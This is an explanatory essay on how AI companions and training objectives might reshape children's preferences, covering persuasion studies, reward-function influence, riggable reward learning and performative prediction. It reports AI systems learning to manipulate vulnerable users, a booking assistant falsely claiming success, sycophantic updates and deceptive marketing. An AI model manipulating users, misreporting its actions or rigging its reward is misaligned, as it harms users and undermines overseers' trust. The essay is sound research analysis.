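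| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Chatted about something else | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

These averages come from the 26 people who experienced both kinds of persuasion and returned for the last rating. Among all 47 who returned, the chatbot's arguments for leniency lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the chatty one. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to steer them, though asking participants directly would have been a better test.

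The result matters for the childhood loop because five minutes is so short. But the chatbot was instructed to persuade, so an ordinary companion may not have the same effect. The researchers also chose acts that earlier volunteers had judged moderately immoral, with only moderate confidence. That left room for judgments to move in either direction, and weakly held opinions are the easiest to change. A judgment about one teacher with a ruler is also narrower than a value. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted slightly at first, but two weeks later the overall difference from the control had disappeared.

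A more technical problem arises because the participant's own first rating decided which way the chatbot pushed. Ratings are noisy. Someone who gives an act a 3 may be in a forgiving mood and would give it a 4 on most other days, so their next rating is likely to be higher even if nobody argues with them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If $m$ is the average rating, $x$ is a first rating and $r$ is the correlation between first and later ratings, then, with ratings equally spread out both times, the expected later rating is

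$$m+r(x-m)$$

The participants' first ratings averaged about 6.1. Suppose that $r$ is 0.7, an invented figure. Even without persuasion, a first rating of 3.2 would then be followed by one of about 4.1, and a first rating of 7.5 by one of about 7.1. The actual ratings after two weeks were 4.7 and 7.0. On these assumptions, regression would account for more than half of the move towards strictness and nearly all of the move towards leniency.

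Teng and colleagues answer this objection by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed over the first five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about moved in both directions. This answers the objection well for the immediate effect. But the control chats were about topics such as pets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the act for another five minutes.

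The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can shift moral judgements within minutes, but much weaker evidence that the shift survives for two weeks. Over those two weeks, the high control ratings fell, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the control ratings were catching up. For the low ratings, the two groups' changes over those weeks did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). A separate overall comparison after two weeks does favour the persuasive chatbot, but it counts regression in the persuasion condition as success in both directions. In the control condition, it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so regression in the high and low ratings tends to cancel out.

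### Other experiments with adults

One experiment tested something close to what Mira's companion does when it tells her that her friend was in the wrong. Sparks (2026), in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*, reports on a study in *Science* in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a relationship after a disagreement. The participants were not schoolchildren, as The Daily Signal's *Research Sheds Light on the Promise and Peril of AI* (2026) points out, and the experiment does not show whether many such conversations would teach someone to prefer flattering advisers.

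AI can also influence people without arguing. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports that biased assistants moved users' views towards the assistants' slant, and that warning users in advance did not prevent it. This is especially relevant to teenagers, many of whom write with AI at school. People may be influenced even when they ask neutral questions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' opinions although the facts were accurate.

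Larger persuasion experiments help put these effects in proportion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had people debate social and political questions with either a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the humans when it had personal information about its opponent, but there was no clear difference when it didn't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and found that tailoring arguments to the person made them only slightly more persuasive. Among participants who were contacted again a month later, roughly 40% of the original shift in opinion remained.

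The evidence on how long these effects last is mixed. The effects of the conspiracy-theory dialogues lasted at least two months, but Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which conformity to other people's opinions wore off within about three days. The dialogues' effects may have lasted longer because conspiracy beliefs depend on factual claims that someone can refute once and for all. A preference for agreement doesn't depend on such claims, so it may fade sooner without reinforcement.

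Many adults are at least willing to listen to AI on moral questions. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to ethical dilemmas with a *New York Times* columnist's published answers to the same dilemmas. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found both equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

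None of these figures carries over directly to a nine-year-old, and multiplying an adult effect by some factor for youth would be guesswork. The effect could be larger in children, because their preferences are weaker to begin with and the robot experiment suggests that they can yield where adults do not. It could also be smaller, because children may follow a long argument less well, and parents and teachers correct them daily.

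### Simulated children

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the children, because no ethics committee would let researchers expose real children to a possibly harmful companion for a month. For each simulated day, one model invents a scene and another speaks as the child. The system tracks the child's state of mind as a set of numbers, such as separation anxiety on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes each by at most 0.2 a day. The chatbot under test replies as a companion or study aid, and the researchers' scoring system rates its replies from 0 (unsafe) to 4 (safe).

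Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots with simulated users aged 3 to 29. The tests covered 24 kinds of risk and three levels of user vulnerability, for a total of 432 trials of 30 simulated days each. Replies about values scored fairly well, at a little over 3. The lowest scores, about 2.6, were for "cognitive trust", which covers whether a chatbot supports users' own thinking or presents itself as an authority. These low scores are a useful warning, because a child who defers to a chatbot as an authority is easier to influence on any subject.

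The researchers also conclude that safety tends to decline over a long relationship. Their main measure is the share of trials in which the average score up to a given day is at least as high as the score on day one. By day 30, that share averaged 47% and ranged from 37.5% to 55.6% across chatbots. But the measure can't distinguish real deterioration from noise, because scores that merely fluctuated around a steady level would also leave about half of the trials below their first day. High starting scores lower the share further, since a trial that opens with a perfect 4 falls below its starting point at the first 3. One of the steepest declines was in how chatbots reinforce rules with the youngest children, where only 17% of trials matched or exceeded their first-day score on this measure, even though the chatbots were relatively good at this overall.

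Even a flawless simulation of this kind would test only how chatbots behave, such as whether a companion keeps flattering a child who has begun to depend on it or stops suggesting that she talk to her parents. It can't show that a real child's values would change as a result, because the simulated child's reactions are a language model's predictions, made within limits that the researchers set. The simulated children might absorb whatever a companion tells them even if real children wouldn't.

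### No long-term study yet

No published study appears to have measured children's values before and after years of AI use. Axios' *Chatbots' new job* reported in July 2025 that there were no long-term studies of how chatbots affect young children. A year later, Shah and Murphy-Reuter still found that evidence on children's relationships with AI was scarce. Boston Children's Hospital had reviewed more than 30 reports and policy papers on children and AI, and only about 5% dealt with relationships and attachment.

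Research on AI in education is growing faster. Stanford's SCALE Initiative, in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counts 52 papers that test its causal effects, up from 20 in the initiative's review eight months earlier. But only five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools.

Studies that follow companion users over time measure outcomes other than values. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had an AI companion. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companion. That suggests people can form this kind of relationship quickly, but the study measured views of the chatbot, not of right and wrong. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, links sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through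 that, to lower well-being. Less human contact could also affect a child's values, since fewer people would be there to contradict the companion.

Surveys of children at a single moment can't show whether AI changes what they value. In the JED Foundation's data, young people who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health, but the foundation's researchers could not tell whether AI had harmed them or whether unhappy children were more likely to seek it out. A survey showing that heavy users of AI companions enjoy being agreed with would have the same problem, because children who already enjoy agreement may be the ones who keep using companions. Researchers have also had little time to study the question. Even a child who started using ChatGPT at nine, within weeks of its release in November 2022, is only about 13 now.

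## Do training methods reward AI for changing what people want?

Long-term data on children may take a decade to arrive, but researchers can already examine the objectives developers use to train AI and work out whether a system would score higher by changing what its users want. The answer depends on whether the system is scored by users' earlier preferences or their later ones. Suppose Mira wants honest criticism at 9 and agreement at 18. An AI companion that always agrees with her would score poorly by her preferences at 9 and well by her preferences at 18.

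### When a person's reward function can change

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions. The usual model has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the AI. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The rule for change becomes

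$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The probability of the next situation $s_{t+1}$ and the person's next cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on the current ones and the AI's action $a_t$. An action can therefore change the standard the person will use to judge the next action.

Sometimes one policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, so a developer doesn't need to choose among those functions. When there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which of the person's possible reward functions should count.

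They define influence by comparison with a policy that does nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. A policy $\pi$ influences a person if

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that training considers. The person would probably develop differently without the AI. Development with and without the AI is hard to compare in children, who change a great deal anyway. Without a companion, Mira might spend the time with a friend or watching YouTube, and she might turn out differently in each case. Kanwal and Tran note that the appropriate baseline depends on a person's stage of development.

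### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. Each version of Bob scores the system's actions differently:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
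| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that training rewards each step according to Bob's preferences at that moment. Doing nothing for $H$ steps gives a total reward of $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout gives $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later one, for a total of $100(H-1)-100$. Doing nothing gives more reward over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing him conspiracy theories gives more over three steps (100 versus 30) or longer, even though Bob strongly objected at the start.

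Lowering Bob's original score because he really hates the idea would not remove the incentive to influence him. At −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still give a higher total score from the thirteenth step onward. Bob the conspiracy theorist could also raise his own scores in response, and there is no principled limit on how far either version of Bob could adjust them.

Bob's numbers can also describe a case that most people would judge more kindly. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now but will be glad of it once she has more energy. The mathematics is the same, so any formula that uses only these scores and transitions must give both cases the same result. A companion that taught Mira to love reading could likewise have the same scores as one that taught her to love flattery.

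### Four ways to count preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Four of them resemble ways in which developers already train AI. In the formulas below, $r_t(\theta)$ is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step $t$:

| Whose judgement counts | What training maximises | Similar practice |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)$ | Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks or viewing over time |
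| The person at the end | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$ | RLHF, where people compare finished answers |
| The person at the start | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)$ | Learning a reward model once, then using it to train long conversations |
| The person now, for the next step only | $r_t(\theta_t)$ | Recommender systems that choose each item for the immediate response |

Using current preferences fails in Bob's case, and it can even favour influence that every version of a person rejects. For example, a person might at first give the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. After being influenced, they give 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for more influence. Both versions would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving the person alone earns the system 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains because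 the influenced person gives higher scores for both options. This example formalises the worry that AI could raise children to be easily satisfied adults.

Scoring by final preferences gives a system even more freedom to influence Bob, because the converted Bob also judges the step that converted him. Influencing him then scores higher after a single step, by 100 to 10. RLHF resembles this objective because a rater scores an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced the rater. The resemblance is loose, since Carroll and colleagues have to treat each word of an answer as a chance to change the rater's preferences, which they admit stretches the idea.

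Training a system on someone's initial preferences looks safer because the system can't gain by changing a standard that is already fixed, but it can also keep the person from changing. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to change his mind. A reward model trained on Mira's preferences at nine could similarly keep her AI companion acting on what she wanted then.

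A system that follows the initial standard can also push a person away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now scores every step at −10.

A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change anyone, but it also fails to account for the later harmful effects of what it does. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a user now but leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations. Suppose a trusting user gives clickbait 10 points and real news 8, while a disillusioned user gives news only 2. Over three steps, showing only news scores 24, while showing clickbait and then news twice scores 14. A system that looks one step ahead still picks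 the clickbait. YouTube explored systems that look further ahead partly to avoid this problem.

### Does a longer horizon help?

A longer horizon exposes the cost of clickbait, but it also gives other kinds of influence more time to pay off. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a simple setting in which a person has two possible reward functions, chance plays no part, and influence can't be undone. Let $\bar r$ be the average number of points per step over an unlimited future, with each step judged by the person's preferences at the time. If

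$$\bar r_{\text{with influence}}-\bar r_{\text{best without influence}}>\varepsilon$$

for some positive number $\varepsilon$, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The reason is that the cost of bringing about the change is limited while the benefit keeps accumulating. If changing someone's taste costs 100 points and then earns one extra point a week, it pays after about two years. A system whose training counts only one conversation would never register the benefit, whereas one whose training counted a whole childhood would.

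The other four objectives refer to how people would have changed without AI, to one specially chosen reward function, or to agreement among all the selves a person could become. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious, often allowing only a system that does nothing. They built their tiny examples to expose failures. The examples show that no objective on the list is safe everywhere, but they do not show how often the failures would occur in practice or rule out a better objective. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

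### When an agent can choose what it learns

A system that learns its goal from people while it is already acting can gain by influencing what they teach it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who stands in for the AI. The child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. It earns 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 point if it is "doctor". The child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother and in effect chooses its own goal.

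Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with. Rigging can be wasteful. Suppose a child chooses a career by asking one parent, and the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right, so it is worse than asking the father by both the banker's standard (9 points instead of 10) and the doctor's (0 instead of 1). The child still asks her, because the child would then be scored as a would-be banker and get 9 points, rather than 1 as a would-be doctor.

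An agent may also avoid learning. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asked neither treated doctor and banker as equally likely to be the right career. It went straight for the banker's money, earning 4.9 points by its own count but −0.1 by the correct standard.

A weaker safeguard, preventing the agent from shifting the expected goal, still leaves room for manipulation. For example, suppose a chess program plays white or black according to a coin toss and is meant to have the goal of making its own colour win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping the colours, so that its goal becomes making its opponent win. Each goal is still equally likely, so the expected goal hasn't changed, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

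The full safeguard is a goal that depends only on facts the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling an agent to follow the instructions people would have put in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. Anything the agent writes in the envelope is then irrelevant. Mira's companion would similarly have to serve the preferences she would have had without it, which nobody can observe directly. Asking her at 18 would be riggable, since the companion has had nine years to affect her answer. The researchers also concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a developer can't easily have both this protection and the freedom to correct a system later.

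### Manipulation learned from user feedback

These results describe ideal agents that find the best policy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether ordinary training would find such policies too. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model towards replies that earned approval, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

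Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted support for a drug habit, the model learned to encourage them. A booking assistant learned to say that a booking had gone through when its tool had failed. When only 2% of the users seeking therapy-style advice were easy to exploit, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and manipulate them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

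The safeguards worked only in part. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk customers out of booking. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

The model mostly exploited preferences that the simulated users already had. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, which left little time to change those preferences. The model came closest to real influence when it advised users on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the dangers. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, and they tested no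 real users. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce much more harm.

### What has happened since 2024

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

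This resembles the clickbait problem because training rewarded immediate approval without accounting for later harm. OpenAI reversed the update after users complained that the model had become too eager to please. People who had grown up with flattering AI companions might have complained less, or later.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a modest bias in ratings into a stronger habit. They define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. Training increases it when agreeing answers are over-represented among those that the reward model scores highly. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores $d$ points more than every correcting answer. If the model agreed with a share $p$ of false beliefs before training, the share afterwards is

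$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\beta d}}{p\,e^{\beta d}+1-p}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Take a model that agrees half the time, and suppose that the ratings imagined for Mira apply to false beliefs too. Her ratings gave a gap of 1.39. With $\beta=1$, the trained model agrees 80% of the time, and with $\beta=2$, 94%. With the gap of 0.41 that she would have produced without her companion, the corresponding results are 60% and 69%. Harder training therefore makes the companion's effect on her taste matter more. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with changes much less.

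Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy. It would limit the damage even if every rater had grown up with a flattering companion. But developers can penalise only traits they have identified. If Mira's companion had instead taught her to prefer short answers, a penalty on agreement would not correct for that preference.

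Ordinary users, not just simulated gullible ones, sometimes reward conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for what it calls disempowerment potential, the risk that a user ends up less in charge of their own beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. This suggests that training on such feedback would push a model towards disempowering users, though it doesn't show that this has happened to any model.

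Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These behaviours appeared even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. Like the 2024 experiment, this is evidence that training for approval can reward deception. Neither study shows a model learning to give people lasting new preferences.

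### From a conversation to a childhood

Developers train AI on episodes far shorter than a childhood, typically scoring an answer, a conversation or a task. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI can't learn a form of influence in training if it takes more steps than the training horizon covers. A companion could learn that flattering Mira from the age of 9 makes her easier to please at 18 only if training connected the early flattery to the later ratings, and no training run follows a child for nine years. Training therefore seems to give AI only a weak direct incentive to raise children into easily satisfied adults.

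The horizon can be longer than it seems, though. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system eventually produces the same behaviour as planning for the whole session. If a company trained a companion to maximise the chance that a child still subscribes a year later, the companion would in effect have a horizon of about a year, which is long enough for some tastes to change.

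Companies can also reward influence on what children want when they choose between finished products. Suppose a company offers two AI companions to 1,000 children each. The first keeps 95% of its users each month and the second keeps 93%, partly because the first leaves children a little fonder of its own style. After two years, the first has about 292 users left and the second about 175, so the company keeps the first and builds its successor from it. This can happen even if nobody at the company knows why the children stayed and neither companion planned to influence them.

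This kind of selection happened quickly with OpenAI's sycophantic update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it because users rated it favourably in A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, argues that validation keeps these users engaged. If so, selection for retention would tend to favour companions that validate.

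But retention doesn't always reward influence. Children may stay with a product because it is useful, or leave one whose praise starts to feel insincere. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* said they did not want a sycophantic bot, and another warned a focus group about flattery designed to keep people talking. Parents can also cancel a subscription. Tests that last a few weeks would miss a change in taste that takes years. Selection for slow influence would therefore have to come from long-term sales, which depend on many other things. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong it is for children's AI companions.

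Influence can also arise without an incentive, as it did when the German mentors changed children without having any score to maximise. Carroll and colleagues include such side effects in their definition, unlike some earlier researchers, who look for cases in which the system gains from the change. Mira's companion might flatter her only because each flattering reply scores well at the time. Her later taste for agreement would then be a by-product that brought the companion no reward, so removing every reward for changing her would not prevent it.

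## What happens when AI is retrained on people it has influenced?

Companies retrain their AI systems repeatedly, so an unplanned effect of one system can carry over into the next. Since 2020, researchers in a field called performative prediction have studied whether such effects fade or accumulate.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise" is performative because saying it makes the promise.

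### A model that changes its own data

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, $D(\theta)$, which gives the data people produce once model θ is in use. A loss, $\ell(z;\theta)$, measures how badly the model fits one piece of data $z$. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that result from its own use:

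$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Developers rarely know the whole distribution map. In practice they collect data under the current model, fit a new model to those data, deploy it and repeat. If $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ retrainings, the next one is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

where "arg min" means the θ with the lowest average loss. A stable point is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk of all. They can differ because a stable point only has to be the best fit to the data it produces. Another model might do better still on the different data that it would produce.

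### An example with agreement

Suppose people score from 0 to 100 how much agreement they want from an adviser, and the average without AI is 40. An AI system at θ gives θ points of agreement. Once people are used to it, their average becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,40+\varepsilon\theta$$

The sensitivity ε is how far people's preferences move when the system moves by one unit. At ε = 0 they don't move, and at ε = 0.5 they move half as far as the system does.

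Suppose also that each retraining fits the new average but overshoots by $b=2$ points. Raters might reward agreement slightly more in the moment than they would on reflection, or training might exaggerate a bias in their ratings, as Shapira and colleagues showed it can for sycophancy. The next system is then at

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\varepsilon)\,40+\varepsilon\theta_t+b$$

and the loop settles where $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t$, which is at $40+b/(1-\varepsilon)$.

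| Sensitivity ε | System settles at | People settle at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 78 | 2 |

Each system still overshoots by 2 points, but people absorb part of the overshoot and pass it on in the next round of data. At ε = 0.9, the first system learns from people at 40 and ends up at 42. People then move to 41.8, so the second system ends up at 43.8, and the third at 45.4. After seven retrainings, the system is at 51.4, about halfway from 42 to 60.

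An ordinary evaluation compares a system with the people who use it now, so it would show a gap of 2 in every row of the table, whether people's tastes had stayed the same or moved by 38 points. Detecting the drift requires a comparison with the original value of 40, which becomes hard to measure once nearly everyone has used the system. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that developers see there are always consistent with the model.

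Without overshoot, the loop in this example returns to 40 from any starting point as long as ε is below 1, so influence alone does not cause lasting drift. If ε is 0.5, a system that starts at 70 moves to 55, then 47.5, then 43.75. The direction of drift also depends on the overshoot. If raters slightly over-rewarded bluntness, so that $b=-2$, the system would fall to 20 at ε = 0.9.

At ε = 1, people's average equals θ whatever θ is, so every position is stable if there is no overshoot. A system at 15 and a system at 90 would both fit their users perfectly, so the data would no longer determine a target. With an overshoot of 2, the system would climb 2 points each round until it reached the top of the scale.

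People might also react against the system. If they moved half a point in the opposite direction for each point the system moved, it would settle at 41.3, closer to 40 than if they had ignored it. So a generation tired of flattery would partly correct the bias.

### When does retraining converge?

Perdomo and colleagues define sensitivity for any kind of data. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

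$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance between the two datasets, which is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one dataset into the other.

Their main theorem also involves two properties of the loss. The number γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the model moves away from its best fit, so a large γ means that the data pin the model down firmly. The number β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data shift by one unit. If

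$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

then retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever the first model was. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

To see why, suppose two developers start with models one unit apart. Their users' data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. Because the loss curves upward by at least γ, the developers' next models are at most βε/γ apart. If βε/γ is below 1, the models get closer every round and converge to the same model. For the squared error $(z-\theta)^2$, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the agreement example.

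Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model's value is ½ or above, and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining then switches the model between 1 and 0 forever. Large neural networks generally violate the curvature condition, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a real chatbot. It still helps identify what matters, which is how strongly people respond to the model compared with how tightly the data constrain it.

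### A stable system can still be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima lie close together when influence is weak. With moderate influence they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably leads to the worst possible model. In one version, a model with parameter $\theta$ leads people to produce data $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z+\theta^2/2$. Each retraining shrinks $\theta$ by a quarter, so $\theta$ approaches 0, where the performative risk, $-0.25\,\theta^2$, is highest.

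"Worst" here refers to the developer's loss, and a low loss may not be good for users. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) studies a model of yes-or-no outcomes in which developers can gain by making people easier to predict.

Suppose that 60 in 100 people would choose the agreeing answer without AI. A system predicts that a share θ will choose it, and the prediction pulls people halfway towards itself, so the real share is $q=0.3+0.5\,\theta$. The system's average squared error has two parts:

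$$(\theta-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The left term is the system's mistake about the overall share. The right term is the uncertainty about individual people, which is greatest when they are evenly split. If the system predicts 60%, it is right about the share, and the error is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. If it predicts 100%, the real share rises to 80%, the figure imagined for Mira. The prediction is wrong about the share, but the total error falls to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 because people have become more alike.

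This incentive depends on how strong the influence is. If the prediction pulled people only a fifth of the way toward itself, the best prediction would be about 63%, which would move the real share to 61%. If it pulled them more than about 44% of the way, the best prediction would be 100%.

Plain retraining would stay at 60% in this case. A developer who worked out how people would respond, and optimised for it, would change them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and it is another form of influence incentive. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that while developers can confirm a model is stable using only the data it produces, to confirm it is optimal they must also know what data every other model would produce. For companions, that would mean finding out how children grow up with each possible design. Companies that just keep retraining are therefore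 more likely to approach a stable point than an optimum.

### What could pull people back?

In the agreement example, people's original taste of 40 pulls the system back each round. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that even a weak pull of this kind can determine where retraining ends up. In Hardt's model, an outcome such as how long people watch a video combines a stable signal, such as the video's quality, with the platform's own prediction, since the platform promotes videos that it expects to do well. Suppose developers rescale the model after each retraining, so that only its ranking of the videos matters. The ranking then converges to the one that quality alone would give, however strong the platform's influence. This holds even if clicks depend 90% on what the platform displays and only 10% on quality.

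This is the best mathematical reason for optimism about the loop, but it preserves the order of people's preferences better than their strength. Hardt shows that the same mathematics applies to choices that follow a logistic curve, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose people choose agreement 60 times in 100, which is a score gap of 0.41, and half of the deployed model's gap is added to their own. With no rescaling or other correction, the gap settles at 0.41/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.81, and people choose agreement 69 times in 100. The direction is right, since people preferred agreement to begin with, but the preference has doubled in strength. That doubling matters in an adviser, where the amount of agreement is important, but not in a video ranking, which needs only the right order.

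A constant bias also counts as a stable signal, because it does not depend on the model. At ε = 0.9, each round of the agreement example adds the same 6 points, 4 from people's original taste and 2 from the overshoot, and retraining can't separate the two. Suppose people originally want 40 points of agreement and 80 of accuracy, and the overshoot affects only agreement. With an overshoot of 2, agreement settles at 60 and accuracy at 80, so accuracy still ranks higher. With an overshoot of 5, agreement settles at 90, above accuracy.

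When an AI is retrained only on the choices of people it has influenced, the starting point can determine the outcome. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who pick their favourite from several outputs. Developers train the next model on the picks, while users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces on average. If the picks are the only training data, an output with a large enough initial advantage becomes the only one the model produces, and users' tastes come to match it. This is a small-scale version of value lock-in. If developers mix in enough data from a fixed outside source, the process always reaches the same end point, whichever output had the initial advantage.

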